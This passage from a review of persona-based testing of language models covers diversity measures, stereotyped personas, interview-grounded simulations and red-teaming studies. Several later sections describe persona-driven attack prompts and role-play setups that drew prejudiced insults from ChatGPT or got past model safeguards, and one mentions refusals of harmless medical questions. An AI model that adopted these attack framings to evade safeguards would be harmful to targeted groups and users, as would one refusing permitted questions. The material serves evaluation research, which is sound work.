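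The result also depends on which statistics a developer uses for comparison. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that a released set stays fixed while the population changes, so the same set can look better or worse depending on the date of the statistics and the people they cover. Even a perfect match on age, sex and region does not guarantee that the set is representative in other ways, so this comparison is only a preliminary check.

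A coverage score can also be high when a group is missing. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) generates questions for testing document-search systems and measures persona coverage by normalised entropy, which is 1 when every declared persona has the same number of questions. Four declared personas with 25 questions each would score 1 even if nobody had declared the night carer.

### Traits that always go together

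Suppose all the night carers in a persona set are women and all the managers are men. Anyone who compares the two jobs is also comparing women with men, and can't separate the two effects. In a small set, a table of sex against job is enough to show the problem.

Large persona sets need a statistical check. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared Nemotron-Personas-Korea, NVIDIA's set of one million generated adults, with official data. The totals for age and sex matched closely, and each province's share was off by an average of 0.06 percentage points. But according to the set's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, so Bae also checked those combinations.

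The check compares Cramér's V, the measure of how strongly two traits are linked, in the set and in the official data:

R = V in the persona set / V in the official data

Bae flagged any pair of traits with R below 0.7. R was about 0.34 (0.080/0.236) for field of study and occupation, and about 0.58 (0.209/0.362) for sex and occupation. Women held 29% of the machine-operating jobs in the persona set but 10% in reality.

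These links are too weak, which is the opposite of a stereotype. Bae notes that we can't tell from the figures whether this reflects a deliberate attempt to avoid stereotypes or plain inaccuracy. Extra female machine operators would probably do little harm to a safety test, but a missing group might. The set has almost no conscripts, for example, though it has about the right number of young men. Bae estimates that 26 to 29% of Korean men aged 19 to 22 are on active military service, compared with 1.1% of the set's men aged 19 to 25.

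The ratio can also miss errors. When Bae reviewed the classification of 757 job titles by hand, R for sex and occupation rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just enough to pass, though the gap for machine operators had hardly changed. The combination of sex, age and employment also passed, with a V of 0.42 against 0.39 in the official data, even though the share of people over 60 in the labour force was about 13 percentage points too low. A lower limit on R cannot catch stereotypes, which make the links between attributes too strong, so a developer would need an upper limit as well.

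### How widely the personas differ

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, a study of a system for producing varied persona sets, measured variety from what personas answer instead of how their descriptions read. Each persona completes a questionnaire on a few traits, usually two or three, and its average answers place it at a point in a space with one dimension per trait. Six measures then describe the whole set:

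- Coverage is the share of the space within a fixed distance of at least one persona. Paglieri and colleagues estimate it by scattering 10,000 random points and counting those with a persona nearby. They choose the distance so that an evenly spread set of the same size would cover about 99% of the space.
- Convex hull volume is the size of the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every persona. With two traits, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
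- Minimum pairwise distance is the distance between the two most similar personas.
- Average pairwise distance is the mean over all pairs.
- Dispersion is the radius of the largest empty region.
- Divergence from an even spread (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0 when the personas are distributed like an evenly spread set, and rises as they bunch together.

Higher is better for the first four measures and lower is better for the last two.

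Suppose six personas each have scores from 0 to 10 for trust in doctors and confidence with technology. Five score low on both, at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the sixth is at (10, 10). The table compares this set with an evenly spread one at (2, 3), (5, 3), (8, 3), (2, 7), (5, 7) and (8, 7).

| Measure | Five clustered, one far away | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 5.5 | 4.7 |
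| Convex hull area | 20 | 24 |
| Minimum pairwise distance | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Coverage (within 3.6) | 39% | 100% |
| Dispersion | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Divergence | 1.34 | 0 |

Average distance is misleading here because it ranks the clustered set above the even one. The sixth persona is far from all the others and is in five of the 15 pairs. It also raises the hull area from 4 to 20, close to the even set's 24, though most of the square is still empty.

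Measuring coverage and dispersion reveals the problem. One of the largest empty regions is centred on (10, 1), so the set has no persona who trusts doctors but struggles with technology, although a medical chatbot will surely have such users.

The divergence figures come from dividing the square into six equal cells. The even set has one persona in each. The clustered set has five in one cell and one in another, which gives

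5/6 × ln 5 + 1/6 × ln 1 ≈ 1.34

The clustered set also does badly on minimum distance, but that measure depends only on the closest pair of personas. Adding one near-duplicate to the even set would bring its minimum distance almost to zero. Paglieri and colleagues found minimum distance the noisiest of the six measures.

All six measures depend on the chosen traits. A night carer and a retired teacher who give the same answers about doctors and technology count as duplicates, whatever else they know. An even spread also gives rare combinations of traits as much weight as common ones, so it does not match a real population.

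A persona set can contain only plausible people and still be very narrow. Paglieri and colleagues compared personas with 1,000 real people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Personas that consisted only of a name all fell within the human range but covered just 28% of it, while real people held back for comparison covered 91%.

### Changing one label at a time

A label-swap test shows how much a single attribute affects the text. The developer changes that attribute, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, generates many texts from each version and compares the two sets. To test the effect of sex on the night carer's questions, for example, the developer would leave out the name Grace and write "a woman" in one version and "a man" in the other.

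Suppose 4 of the woman's 50 questions are about lifting residents, compared with 20 of the man's 50. The difference is 32 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the developer noticed this topic only after reading the questions, a fresh batch from each version would be a fairer test.

A gap between the two versions might still be accurate. Perhaps colleagues do call on male carers for heavy lifting, and only a comparison with real carers' questions could show whether the model exaggerates this. Finding no gap isn't reassuring either, because the model may have ignored the label. Comparing the two versions will also miss any cliché that appears in both.

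Researchers have used this design mainly to test models, as Zhou and colleagues did with their paired prompts. Amin and colleagues describe another example, in which ChatGPT-3.5 worked on 24 sets of reasoning problems under 19 personas and showed stereotypical bias with 80% of them.

A persona label can also describe the user. Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Akpinar and colleagues in which models answered factual questions differently, and sometimes refused to answer, when users disclosed details about their identity, expertise or beliefs.

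*The Personality Trap* (2026) tests the reverse, whether personality traits affect the demographics that models assign to a persona. Models wrote a persona to fit each of 826 simulated responses to a personality questionnaire, then did so again with some traits pushed to an extreme. The analysis compared the demographic attributes the models assigned. If more anxious answers led to more female personas, for instance, the model would be linking anxiety with women even though the prompt had not mentioned sex.

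### Can group members tell the difference?

Label swaps show what a model does with an attribute, but not whether the text sounds right to people who have it. To check that, a developer can collect real questions from some carers, mix them with generated ones of similar length, and ask other carers whether a carer could have written each question. The judges must not know which questions are real. The real questions are essential because otherwise a judge who accepted everything would give the personas a perfect score.

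Here is how the results might look, with people from outside care work as a second set of judges:

| Judges | Real questions accepted | Generated questions accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 85% | 45% | 1.2 |
| People who have never worked in care | 85% | 80% | 0.2 |

These personas would convince most outsiders but fail with carers. A developer who had asked only colleagues in the office would have approved them.

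Carers also rejected 15% of the real questions in this example, so a rejection doesn't prove that a question is unrealistic. An unusual colleague may have written it. The test can't replace the measures of spread, because carers judge each question separately and would pass 50 versions of a convincing question about crushed tablets.

Arsal and colleagues used a similar design when they had blind people judge accounts of crossing a road, but people had written all of those accounts. Amin and colleagues describe Turing-style tests in which readers tried to tell generated personas from human-written ones. These tests show whether a generated persona resembles a designer's work, but the designer may also be an outsider to the group described. In another study, 127 clinical and educational experts compared generated and human-written personas for obesity research. They could judge medical accuracy,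 but clinicians still see patients from the outside.

### How current tools check their sets

*PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated people to test surveys, chatbots and a shopping site. For each application, it ranks personas from the American version of NVIDIA's set by how closely their profiles match the application's description, and keeps the closest 50. It then represents each profile by its words, sorts the 50 into three to six clusters, and measures the average distance between profiles.

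That distance was 0.82 or 0.83 for every application, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of words) to 1 (no words in common). Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the users are diverse, but personas described in different words can still have the same concerns. Liu and colleagues also don't report the distance for 50 personas picked at random, which would show whether the selection had narrowed the range.

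They also report silhouette scores, which compare how close a persona is to its own cluster with how close it is to the next nearest one. A score near 1 means the clusters are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Their scores were between 0.09 and 0.21, so they sensibly treat the clusters as loose themes.

The clusters were still useful because they revealed a difference that an overall average would have hidden. Salon workers and nail professionals rated the beauty chatbot lower than people who wanted everyday products did, because it could not meet their professional needs.

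The selection method may leave out ordinary users, however. The published examples include a nail artist for the beauty chatbot, an accounting clerk for finance, a medical assistant for medicine and an actor for film. Liu and colleagues may have picked these examples because they are vivid, but a search for profiles that resemble a description of a medical chatbot will favour people who work in medicine, and most patients don't. Measuring the distances among the 50 chosen profiles can't show which kinds of users are missing.

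The source data also has faults. Bae found that the share of women among construction labourers in the American set was more than 12 times too high.

People also gave the simulated users high scores for staying true to their personas. These scores measure how well the model followed the profile, not whether a real nail artist would have behaved the same way. Liu and colleagues leave a comparison with real users to future work.

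Checks like these go further than many projects do. In the review by Amin and colleagues, 44 articles described some form of evaluation. Of these, 17 assessed the descriptions, 16 the personas' behaviour, seven the effects of using them and five the process of creating them. People acted as judges in 25, and language models were involved in 12. Several articles used a rating scale with items such as credibility, clarity and consistency. Rating personas one by one on such a scale does not test whether the set leaves out a group, such as night carers.

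### Reporting the personas that failed

Some faults appear only when the personas are used with the target model, so a developer should plan in advance what to record. Deng and colleagues advise reporting failed personas along with successful ones. This matters because nobody can calculate a success rate without counting the failures.

Suppose a model gives 12 unsafe responses to a young mother and 12 to a rural retiree. If the mother made 100 requests and the retiree made 400, the rates are 12% and 3%, so a report that lists only the counts would make it seem that the model treats them alike.

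Deng and colleagues argue that if a model's safeguards work for the retiree but not for the young mother, the fault is in the model, just as unequal error rates between groups count as a fault in other software. A list of the most "effective" identities would encourage developers to suspect some users, when they should repair the safeguards for everyone.

This reading is fair only if both personas made the same requests, as in a label-swap test but not in PersonaTeaming. Even then, 20 personas form 190 pairs, and if each persona made 100 requests, a few pairs might differ by as much as 12% versus 3% by chance alone. A developer should repeat the test on any suspicious pair before calling the difference a fault.

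Unsafe responses are only one way a model can fail some users more than others. Deng and colleagues want refusals, tone, hedging and helpfulness to be equally good across users. A model also fails when it refuses the retiree's harmless question about medicines, but an attack success rate would count that refusal in the model's favour.

Results are hardest to interpret when a persona leads to no successful attacks, because the model may protect that kind of user well or the persona may have produced requests too weak to test any model. Publishing the failed prompts along with the count would let others judge which explanation is more likely.

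## How can a persona set be made more varied and less stereotyped?

A developer can reword the persona prompts, describe situations instead of group traits, search for personas that cover a wide range of chosen traits, sample from population data, or interview real people. Rewording takes little effort and removes some stereotyped language, and searching makes the set more varied. Surveys and interviews can bring a persona's answers closer to a real person's, but mainly on the subjects they covered. Nearly all of this evidence comes from survey answers and self-descriptions, and hardly any from attack prompts.

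### Rewording the prompt

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, looked at the prompts in 47 papers and found that researchers writing a persona prompt choose both its format and how it signals identity. The prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), use the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or take the form of a short interview in which the persona has already stated her gender and race and the model supplies her next answer. It can signal identity with an ordinary phrase, with labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only with a title and surname, such as Ms. Hernandez.

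Lutz and colleagues tried all nine combinations on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The personas covered 15 groups, one for each pairing of five races or ethnicities with three genders. For each group and prompt, the models wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios. The researchers counted the marked words with the method from *Marked Personas*, trained a classifier to tell the groups apart, and measured how much the texts within a group differed in meaning.

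Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models. Fewer of the Black personas described themselves with words such as "resilience", and fewer of the non-White personas dwelt on their heritage. The texts also varied more in meaning, except in Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Those two models did worst overall, while the smallest, OLMo-2-7B, did best.

The prompt format also affected which language the models wrote in. When OLMo-2-32B was told to "think of" a person with an explicit Hispanic label, it wrote almost 99% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the prompts were in English. In the interview format, it wrote them all in English. The interview format did not help every model, however. With the same labels, Llama-3.1-8B switched language slightly more often in interviews (12.6%) than when addressed directly (8.3%).

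#### Fewer stereotypes, or a weaker signal?

A prompt that made a model ignore the persona's group would also produce few marked words. Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions for comparison, and they assumed that a model should not distinguish groups by race or gender in this task. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that real people's answers do contain some distinguishing words.

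Lutz and colleagues also had the models answer 100 opinion survey questions as members of eight of the groups, then measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from that of real Americans. A perfect match scores 0, and random answers score 0.25. For OLMo-2-7B, the interview format with a stated identity scored 0.12 on average, and every other combination scored 0.14. Using names instead of stated identities therefore brought that model no closer to real opinions, even in an interview. The interview format seems the better choice, because it reduced stereotyped wording and, when the identity was stated, slightly improved the answers.

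Other evidence suggests that names are a weak signal. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models various clues about who the user was and compared the responses across ages, genders and races. This is a different task from playing a persona. A name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) produced significant differences between groups in only 1 of 24 comparisons. Real conversation histories, the most natural clue, produced them in 9, and an explicit statement by the user about who they were produced them in 20. Weeber and colleagues recommend testing with several kinds of clue, since a finding from one may not hold for another.

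Names can also mislead a model. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to write about people in France, including a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris.

### Describing a situation instead of a group

Deng and colleagues advise developers to "ground traits in situation, not essence". A persona file should state what someone does and what has happened to them, such as working a night shift or losing trust in institutions after a particular experience, rather than traits that people of that kind supposedly share.

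Their own yoga instructor shows why. Shortened, her file reads roughly like this:

> Kimi, 27, is a Japanese yoga instructor in Pittsburgh. She is calm and patient, often mentions mindfulness, recommends natural remedies, and may distrust mainstream medicine and technology.

Here is a version that follows the advice, with invented details:

> Kimi, 27, teaches at two yoga studios in Pittsburgh, which pay her by the class. She has a background in computer science and plans her classes with an AI assistant. Last year a doctor blamed her wrist pain on stress, but a scan later showed a torn ligament, so she now reads up on things before she books an appointment. A regular student just said she is four months pregnant and wants to keep coming on Thursdays. Kimi doesn't want to lose or hurt her, and the class starts in two hours.

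The new file leaves out the calm manner and the mindfulness because a model will add those anyway. It gives her distrust of medicine a cause and a limit, and it gives her a reason to write to a chatbot tonight. A model given the original file might well generate a request for a herbal remedy for anxiety. Given the new one, it might generate "student is 4 months pregnant, what do i cut from tonights class", a harmless question that could lead to injury if answered carelessly.

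The new version also leaves out that Kimi is Japanese, because that is irrelevant to the problem. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot treats Japanese users differently should restore that detail and run a label-swap test.

This method takes only writing time, but the writer has to know the persona's work. A yoga teacher might find the pregnant student too obvious an example, or say that the real worry is insurance. Asking a model to supply the situation brings back the problem of stereotyping. One practitioner in the PersonaTeaming study wanted the tool to give a journalist persona the motives typical of the job, such as exposing wrongdoing, but a typical motive is a stereotype of the role. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) cites research in which more model-written persona content made simulated opinions more skewed.

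Deng and colleagues also expect their advice to make attacks more successful, but their experiments did not isolate the effect of motives. Nobody has compared the two kinds of file directly. A rewritten persona suits only a few questions, so a varied set needs many situations.

### Searching for variety

Asking a model for "diverse personas" usually produces a cluster of similar, agreeable people. Paglieri and colleagues instead searched for a program that generates varied sets of personas. The program takes a short description of a setting, such as customers of a food delivery app, and a few traits on which people there might differ. It first assigns each persona an approximate position on each trait, then has a model write the full persona.

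The search improved the program itself:

1. A model wrote 50 questionnaires on different subjects. The researchers used 30 for the search, 10 for validation and 10 for the final test.
2. Each candidate program generated 25 personas for a questionnaire, and a model answered the questions as each of them.
3. The six measures of spread scored the answers.
4. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite code, altered the better programs, and the cycle began again. It ran for 500 rounds.

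One starting program chose evenly scattered positions on the traits before a model wrote anything. Most of the best programs ended up doing this, presumably because it stops a model from returning to the characters it produces most often. They also replaced invented childhood memories with beliefs and everyday decision rules, and gave examples of the persona's behaviour in various situations. This fits Deng and colleagues' advice, although the search rewarded variety and did not measure stereotyping.

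On the ten test questionnaires, the best program covered 82% of the possible range of answers, while four alternatives covered between 44% and 73%. The table gives the methods' results on two further tests. The first compared the personality scores of 100 personas from each method with those of real people. In the second, personas reacted to the default plans of two imaginary products, and a model listed the problems they raised.

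| Method | Human range covered | Food delivery problems found | Relocation problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| NVIDIA personas based on US statistics | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Personas with invented childhood memories | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Names only | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

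The advantage over names alone is large, but the advantage over one rewrite by a good model is modest, and for food delivery it is within the margin of error. The product percentages are shares of all the problems that any generated persona raised, so the total leaves out problems that real customers have but no persona mentioned.

The search took about three days on specialised hardware and 25 million calls to a small model. Developers don't have to repeat it, because Paglieri and colleagues released the best programs, which also worked with models not used in the search.

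#### Are people with rare combinations of traits realistic?

A program that generates personas across an entire range could produce some impossible people, so Paglieri and colleagues checked for this. Three models judged between 93% and 99% of 1,000 personas to be realistic, and the few they rejected were mildly odd, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge fund manager. In the personality test, 98% of the personas scored within the range of real people.

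These checks make it unlikely that the program produces nonsense, but they do not rule out stereotypes. The models that judged realism probably share many of the assumptions of the model that wrote the personas. A persona can also match a real person's scores and still have a clichéd life story. If the program's prompt describes someone who trusts doctors and struggles with technology, a model may well write a lonely widower of 82, though a busy farmer of 45 would fit the same description.

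One problem the evolved personas found in the food delivery app was that older people might need to order by landline. This is worth checking, but it is also what most outsiders would guess about older people. Other problems were less predictable, such as a shared fridge without space for a week's meals, or a rental deposit due before the first salary arrives. A wider set can contain both more real concerns and more stereotypes.

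### Sampling from a real population

Population data can keep a set from being full of marketing managers, but it specifies only what the statistics record. The NVIDIA personas follow American demographic statistics, but a model still had to make up everything else, so they covered less of the human personality range than the evolved program did. They also represent only the American population, and they did much worse on the relocation product, which was about moving to London.

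In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from people's beliefs instead of their demographics. They sampled real respondents from the World Values Survey and turned their answers on subjects such as religion, authority and family into sentences. Twelve models then used these descriptions to answer other questions from the survey. For most combinations of model and country, the average answers were closer to the real ones than when the models were given demographic personas or only a country's name. The gains were largest for countries that models usually simulate badly, such as Ghana, and a fairly small number of personas was enough to achieve most of the improvement.

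The answers were still less varied than people's. Raising the temperature would spread them out, but it would also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Here p is the old probability of an answer, r is its position on the scale, T is the temperature, and β is whatever number keeps the average where it was. Take a three-point scale:

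| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 56% | 42% | 2.40 |
| Temperature 2 | 9% | 49% | 42% | 2.33 |
| Temperature 2 with correction | 7% | 46% | 47% | 2.40 |

This correction brought the spread of answers much closer to that of real people, but it makes each persona less certain instead of making the personas differ more from each other. It also works only for answers on a numbered scale, so it can't widen a set of written questions.

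Existing survey data costs little to use. For the care-home chatbot, though, the World Values Survey could show what a carer thinks about authority but not how often residents refuse their medication.

### Building personas from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer asked about their life stories, work, families and views on society, and asked follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then completed surveys, economic games with real money and several experiments, and repeated these two weeks later.

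An earlier version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used GPT-4o. The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares five kinds of persona for each participant. The table shows how well each kind predicted answers the model had not seen.

| What the model received | Social survey accuracy | Personality (correlation) | Economic games (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
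| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph by the participant | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The participant's own answers, repeated | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always choosing the most common answer to each social survey question would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the demographic personas added almost nothing. A short paragraph participants wrote about their background and personality was no better.

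*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites the earlier, often quoted result that interview-based personas reached 85% of participants' own consistency. In the revised data, these personas reach 87% (69.4/79.5). But the baseline of always choosing the most common answer reaches 75% (59.3/79.5) without any information about the individual.

The richer personas were less stereotyped. Park and colleagues checked whether each persona's answers agreed more with the real person's or with a prediction from age, gender, race and politics. Personas based on self-written paragraphs agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points, while those combining surveys and interviews agreed more with the real person, by 3.6 points. The combined personas' answers also varied more, with a standard deviation 87% as large as that of human answers, compared with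 70% for personas based on demographic facts.

Differences in accuracy between groups changed less. The gap between political groups was 7.9 points with demographic facts and 5.2 with the combined data. Interviews alone did not significantly narrow that gap, and they widened the one between racial groups by 1.8 points.

A developer might not need the full two-hour transcript. With a random 80% of it removed, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary reached 68.7%, so the gains came mostly from the facts rather than the way people talked. This is useful to anyone predicting survey answers, but it means the study is little help in judging whether a persona would type like the person it represents.

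#### When interviews did not help

Later studies had mixed results. For *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind PersonaTeaming) interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors for half an hour. Personas built from these interviews predicted reactions to real advertisements better than demographic personas did. But interviews with follow-up questions led to no better predictions than interviews with a fixed list of questions.

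Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found no benefit from giving GPT-5 full interviews with 46 people when it predicted their choices in moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 was right 40.0% of the time with the interviews and 39.2% with no information about the person. Picking the most common choice was right 40.7% of the time. For 85% of the errors on the multiple-choice questions, a second model found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's actual choice. The same transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types.

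The detailed personas that Peng and colleagues tested also barely beat demographic ones on accuracy. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is how closely the information matches the questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but the interview still covered many of the same areas of life. It contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The interview didn't help in the economic games, where a life story gives little clue to the choice.

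This suggests interviewing the night carer for half an hour about last week's shifts instead of two hours about her childhood. Deng, Liu and colleagues estimate that each half-hour AI interview costs about $33, including payment to the participant, so interviewing 30 carers would cost about $1,000. Professional interviewers charge about $150 per half hour. For the same money, AI interviews with follow-up questions uncovered more customer needs than either a fixed list of questions or a human interviewer. Interviews may therefore be more useful for collecting situations to write into personas than for copying individuals.

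#### Privacy and consent

A two-hour life story is hard to make anonymous. Park and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms but warned participants that others might still recognise them, and that future models might infer more from the data than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the researchers will honour requests to delete data. The team has not released the interviews or the personas built from them, and the consent terms allow only academic research. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that simulates human behaviour, but it cannot use this data.

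A company that wants interview-based personas for its own tests would therefore need to collect its own interviews, and it should ask interviewees to consent to that specific use. Someone who agrees to help simulate survey answers has not obviously agreed to have a model write criminal requests in their name. A carer's interview will also contain details about residents who have not consented. Mixing situations from several carers and removing identifying details would reduce both risks, though the resulting personas would no longer represent any one person.

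### What has been tried on attack prompts

PersonaTeaming tested its own personas on attack prompts but did not test versions rewritten to follow Deng and colleagues' advice. None of the studies of interview-style prompts, evolved programs, value personas or real interviews generated attack prompts, although Paglieri and colleagues mention red teaming as a possible use.

Success on a survey may not carry over to red teaming. A mutator would have to invent a harmful motive for a persona based on a real carer, as it did for Sarah, and more realistic personas could even lower the attack success rate. Such personas seem better suited to finding harmless questions with dangerous answers, but a developer would then have to drop the instruction to make every prompt harmful.

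## What can people with relevant experience add that generated personas cannot?

People with relevant experience can notice harms that developers never thought to look for, and they judge some responses differently from outsiders. There is less evidence that they are better at making a model misbehave. None of the studies below tested the same model with both generated personas and real members of the same group, so any comparison between the two is indirect.

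### Harms that users found first

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people found harmful behaviour in software while using it for their own purposes. None involves a chatbot, but they show what developers' tests can miss.

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself on a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's cropping program cut the colleague out of the preview. The user flipped the picture, and the preview still showed only him. Other people then ran their own tests, putting the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the program preferred McConnell's red tie, but swapping the ties gave the same result. Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it. After the users' tests,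 it promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

A product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in a program that captions images. The team learned only after release that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". An engineer noticed that Google Translate translated Persian condolences into English as congratulations when the message was addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. A persona could have generated the Persian message, but a tester who couldn't read Persian would have seen nothing wrong with the translation.

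The man who noticed the cropping problem was white, so he was not in the group it affected. He had a picture that showed the problem, and he was already writing about a video program that had failed to recognise his colleague's face. Some of what experience adds may therefore come from being in a situation where the fault appears.

These cases can't show how often users are right, because Shen and colleagues looked for prominent examples. Small business owners believed that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising, but nobody proved it and their lawsuits failed. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10, but hardly anyone outside the site paid attention. A complaint that Twitter's program had cropped out two women's heads led to little testing. Developers who wait for a public outcry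 will miss some real faults and investigate others that may not exist.

### Do group members judge and attack differently?

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind. 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it break a given rule. Some had to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women. Members of the targeted group were meant to carry out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half. Members and outsiders also rated the conversations.

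| Measure | Group members | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech conversations rated as breaking the rule | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations rated as breaking the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if membership made no difference. Only the first gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. Members were more likely to see hate speech, but they were no better at producing the violation they were asked for.

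The paper also reports a combined rating for hate speech and stereotypes, but its figure for outsiders is 30% in the text and 38% or 39% in the tables. None of these can be an average of the two separate rates, which are both about 41%, so the separate rates are a safer guide.

The raters' written reasons may explain the gap. Members more often objected when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or used a flattering stereotype, while outsiders more often accepted a disclaimer as enough to make a response safe. In automated testing, a judge model that treats disclaimers as outsiders do would pass some responses that members would reject.

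However, a higher rate of flagging is not necessarily more accurate, since there was no independent standard to check it against. Members and outsiders also mostly rated different conversations, and only 17% were rated by both. The instructions described a group's members as best placed to judge harm to it, which could have encouraged members to flag more.

#### Turning discrimination into test prompts

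Members and outsiders may write different attacks even though their success rates were equal. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Korean students and graduates to draw out prejudice against people like themselves. All had attended universities outside Seoul, and many Koreans look down on those universities. The participants could use templates for standard tricks such as role play, but they supplied the situations themselves.

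One participant, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He had ChatGPT play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then phones a friend about him. ChatGPT added insults that were not in the prompt, saying the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Another participant told the chatbot to play her best friend, then asked whether she should still go on a blind date with a graduate of a regional university.

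A model given the persona "graduate of a regional university" might generate a job interview scenario, which participants also used. The phone call after the tutor leaves is harder to guess, because the tutor himself would not normally hear it.

The participants also objected to some responses that contained no insults. In 27 cases, they marked a passage as harmful because it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it, though an outsider might well have called the passage realistic.

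Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts (63%) successful. This is weak evidence of their skill, because they rated their own attacks and nobody from a prestigious university tried the same task. Several participants believed that outsiders could not have asked such good questions, but the study did not test this.

### What practitioners did with personas

Deng and colleagues' user study put people and generated personas together. They recruited 11 practitioners who evaluate or red-team AI systems for a living, through the researchers' own contacts. Each practitioner worked through three sessions in the same order:

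1. For about 10 minutes, they rewrote three seed prompts by hand.
2. For another 10 minutes, they used Rainbow Teaming's menu of risk categories and attack styles.
3. For about 30 minutes, they wrote personas, had the program rewrite prompts in those voices, and edited the results.

Ten of the 11 practitioners wrote at least one persona about themselves. These personas contained hobbies such as cooking, hiking and video games, and often a profession or cultural background. Invented characters had skills instead. Jake, for example, is a spy who speaks three languages and poses as an English teacher in Moscow. The researchers had divided their own personas in much the same way.

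Hobbies may make a persona feel authentic to its writer without giving the model anything useful. One practitioner wrote that they worked on AI safety and liked rock climbing. Many people outside the field could have written that description, and it leaves out what the practitioner had learned from the job. Real people can apparently write thin personas of themselves when the format encourages it.

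Writing as "I" also made practitioners more cautious about harmful content. One said it "felt too close and I kept pulling back". An invented character gave them some distance, but also took them further from their own experience.

#### Why unrealistic prompts were still useful

The prompt in which a product designer resents accessibility work came from a persona a practitioner wrote in the first person. The prompt pleasantly surprised the practitioner and got past the model's safeguards. Others also said the program suggested directions they would not have thought of, even when the prompts didn't sound like them.

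A bad imitation can be useful when someone is there to correct it. When the program suggested using a persona's technical skill, one practitioner reversed the idea and wrote as a researcher who lacked technical support and had an urgent deadline, and that version worked. In a fully automated run, the original suggestion would have gone straight to the target model.

#### How much can 11 people establish?

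Practitioners who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Deng and colleagues suggest that testers spend their time editing prompts instead of writing more personas.

This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.35 to 0.94 for editing and from −0.91 to −0.14 for personas, so either relationship could be modest or very strong. With only 11 people, a correlation must be above about 0.60 or below about −0.60 to be statistically significant. Deng and colleagues also reported only the results that seemed robust and left out other comparisons as too uncertain, which tends to make the published results look stronger than the true relationships.

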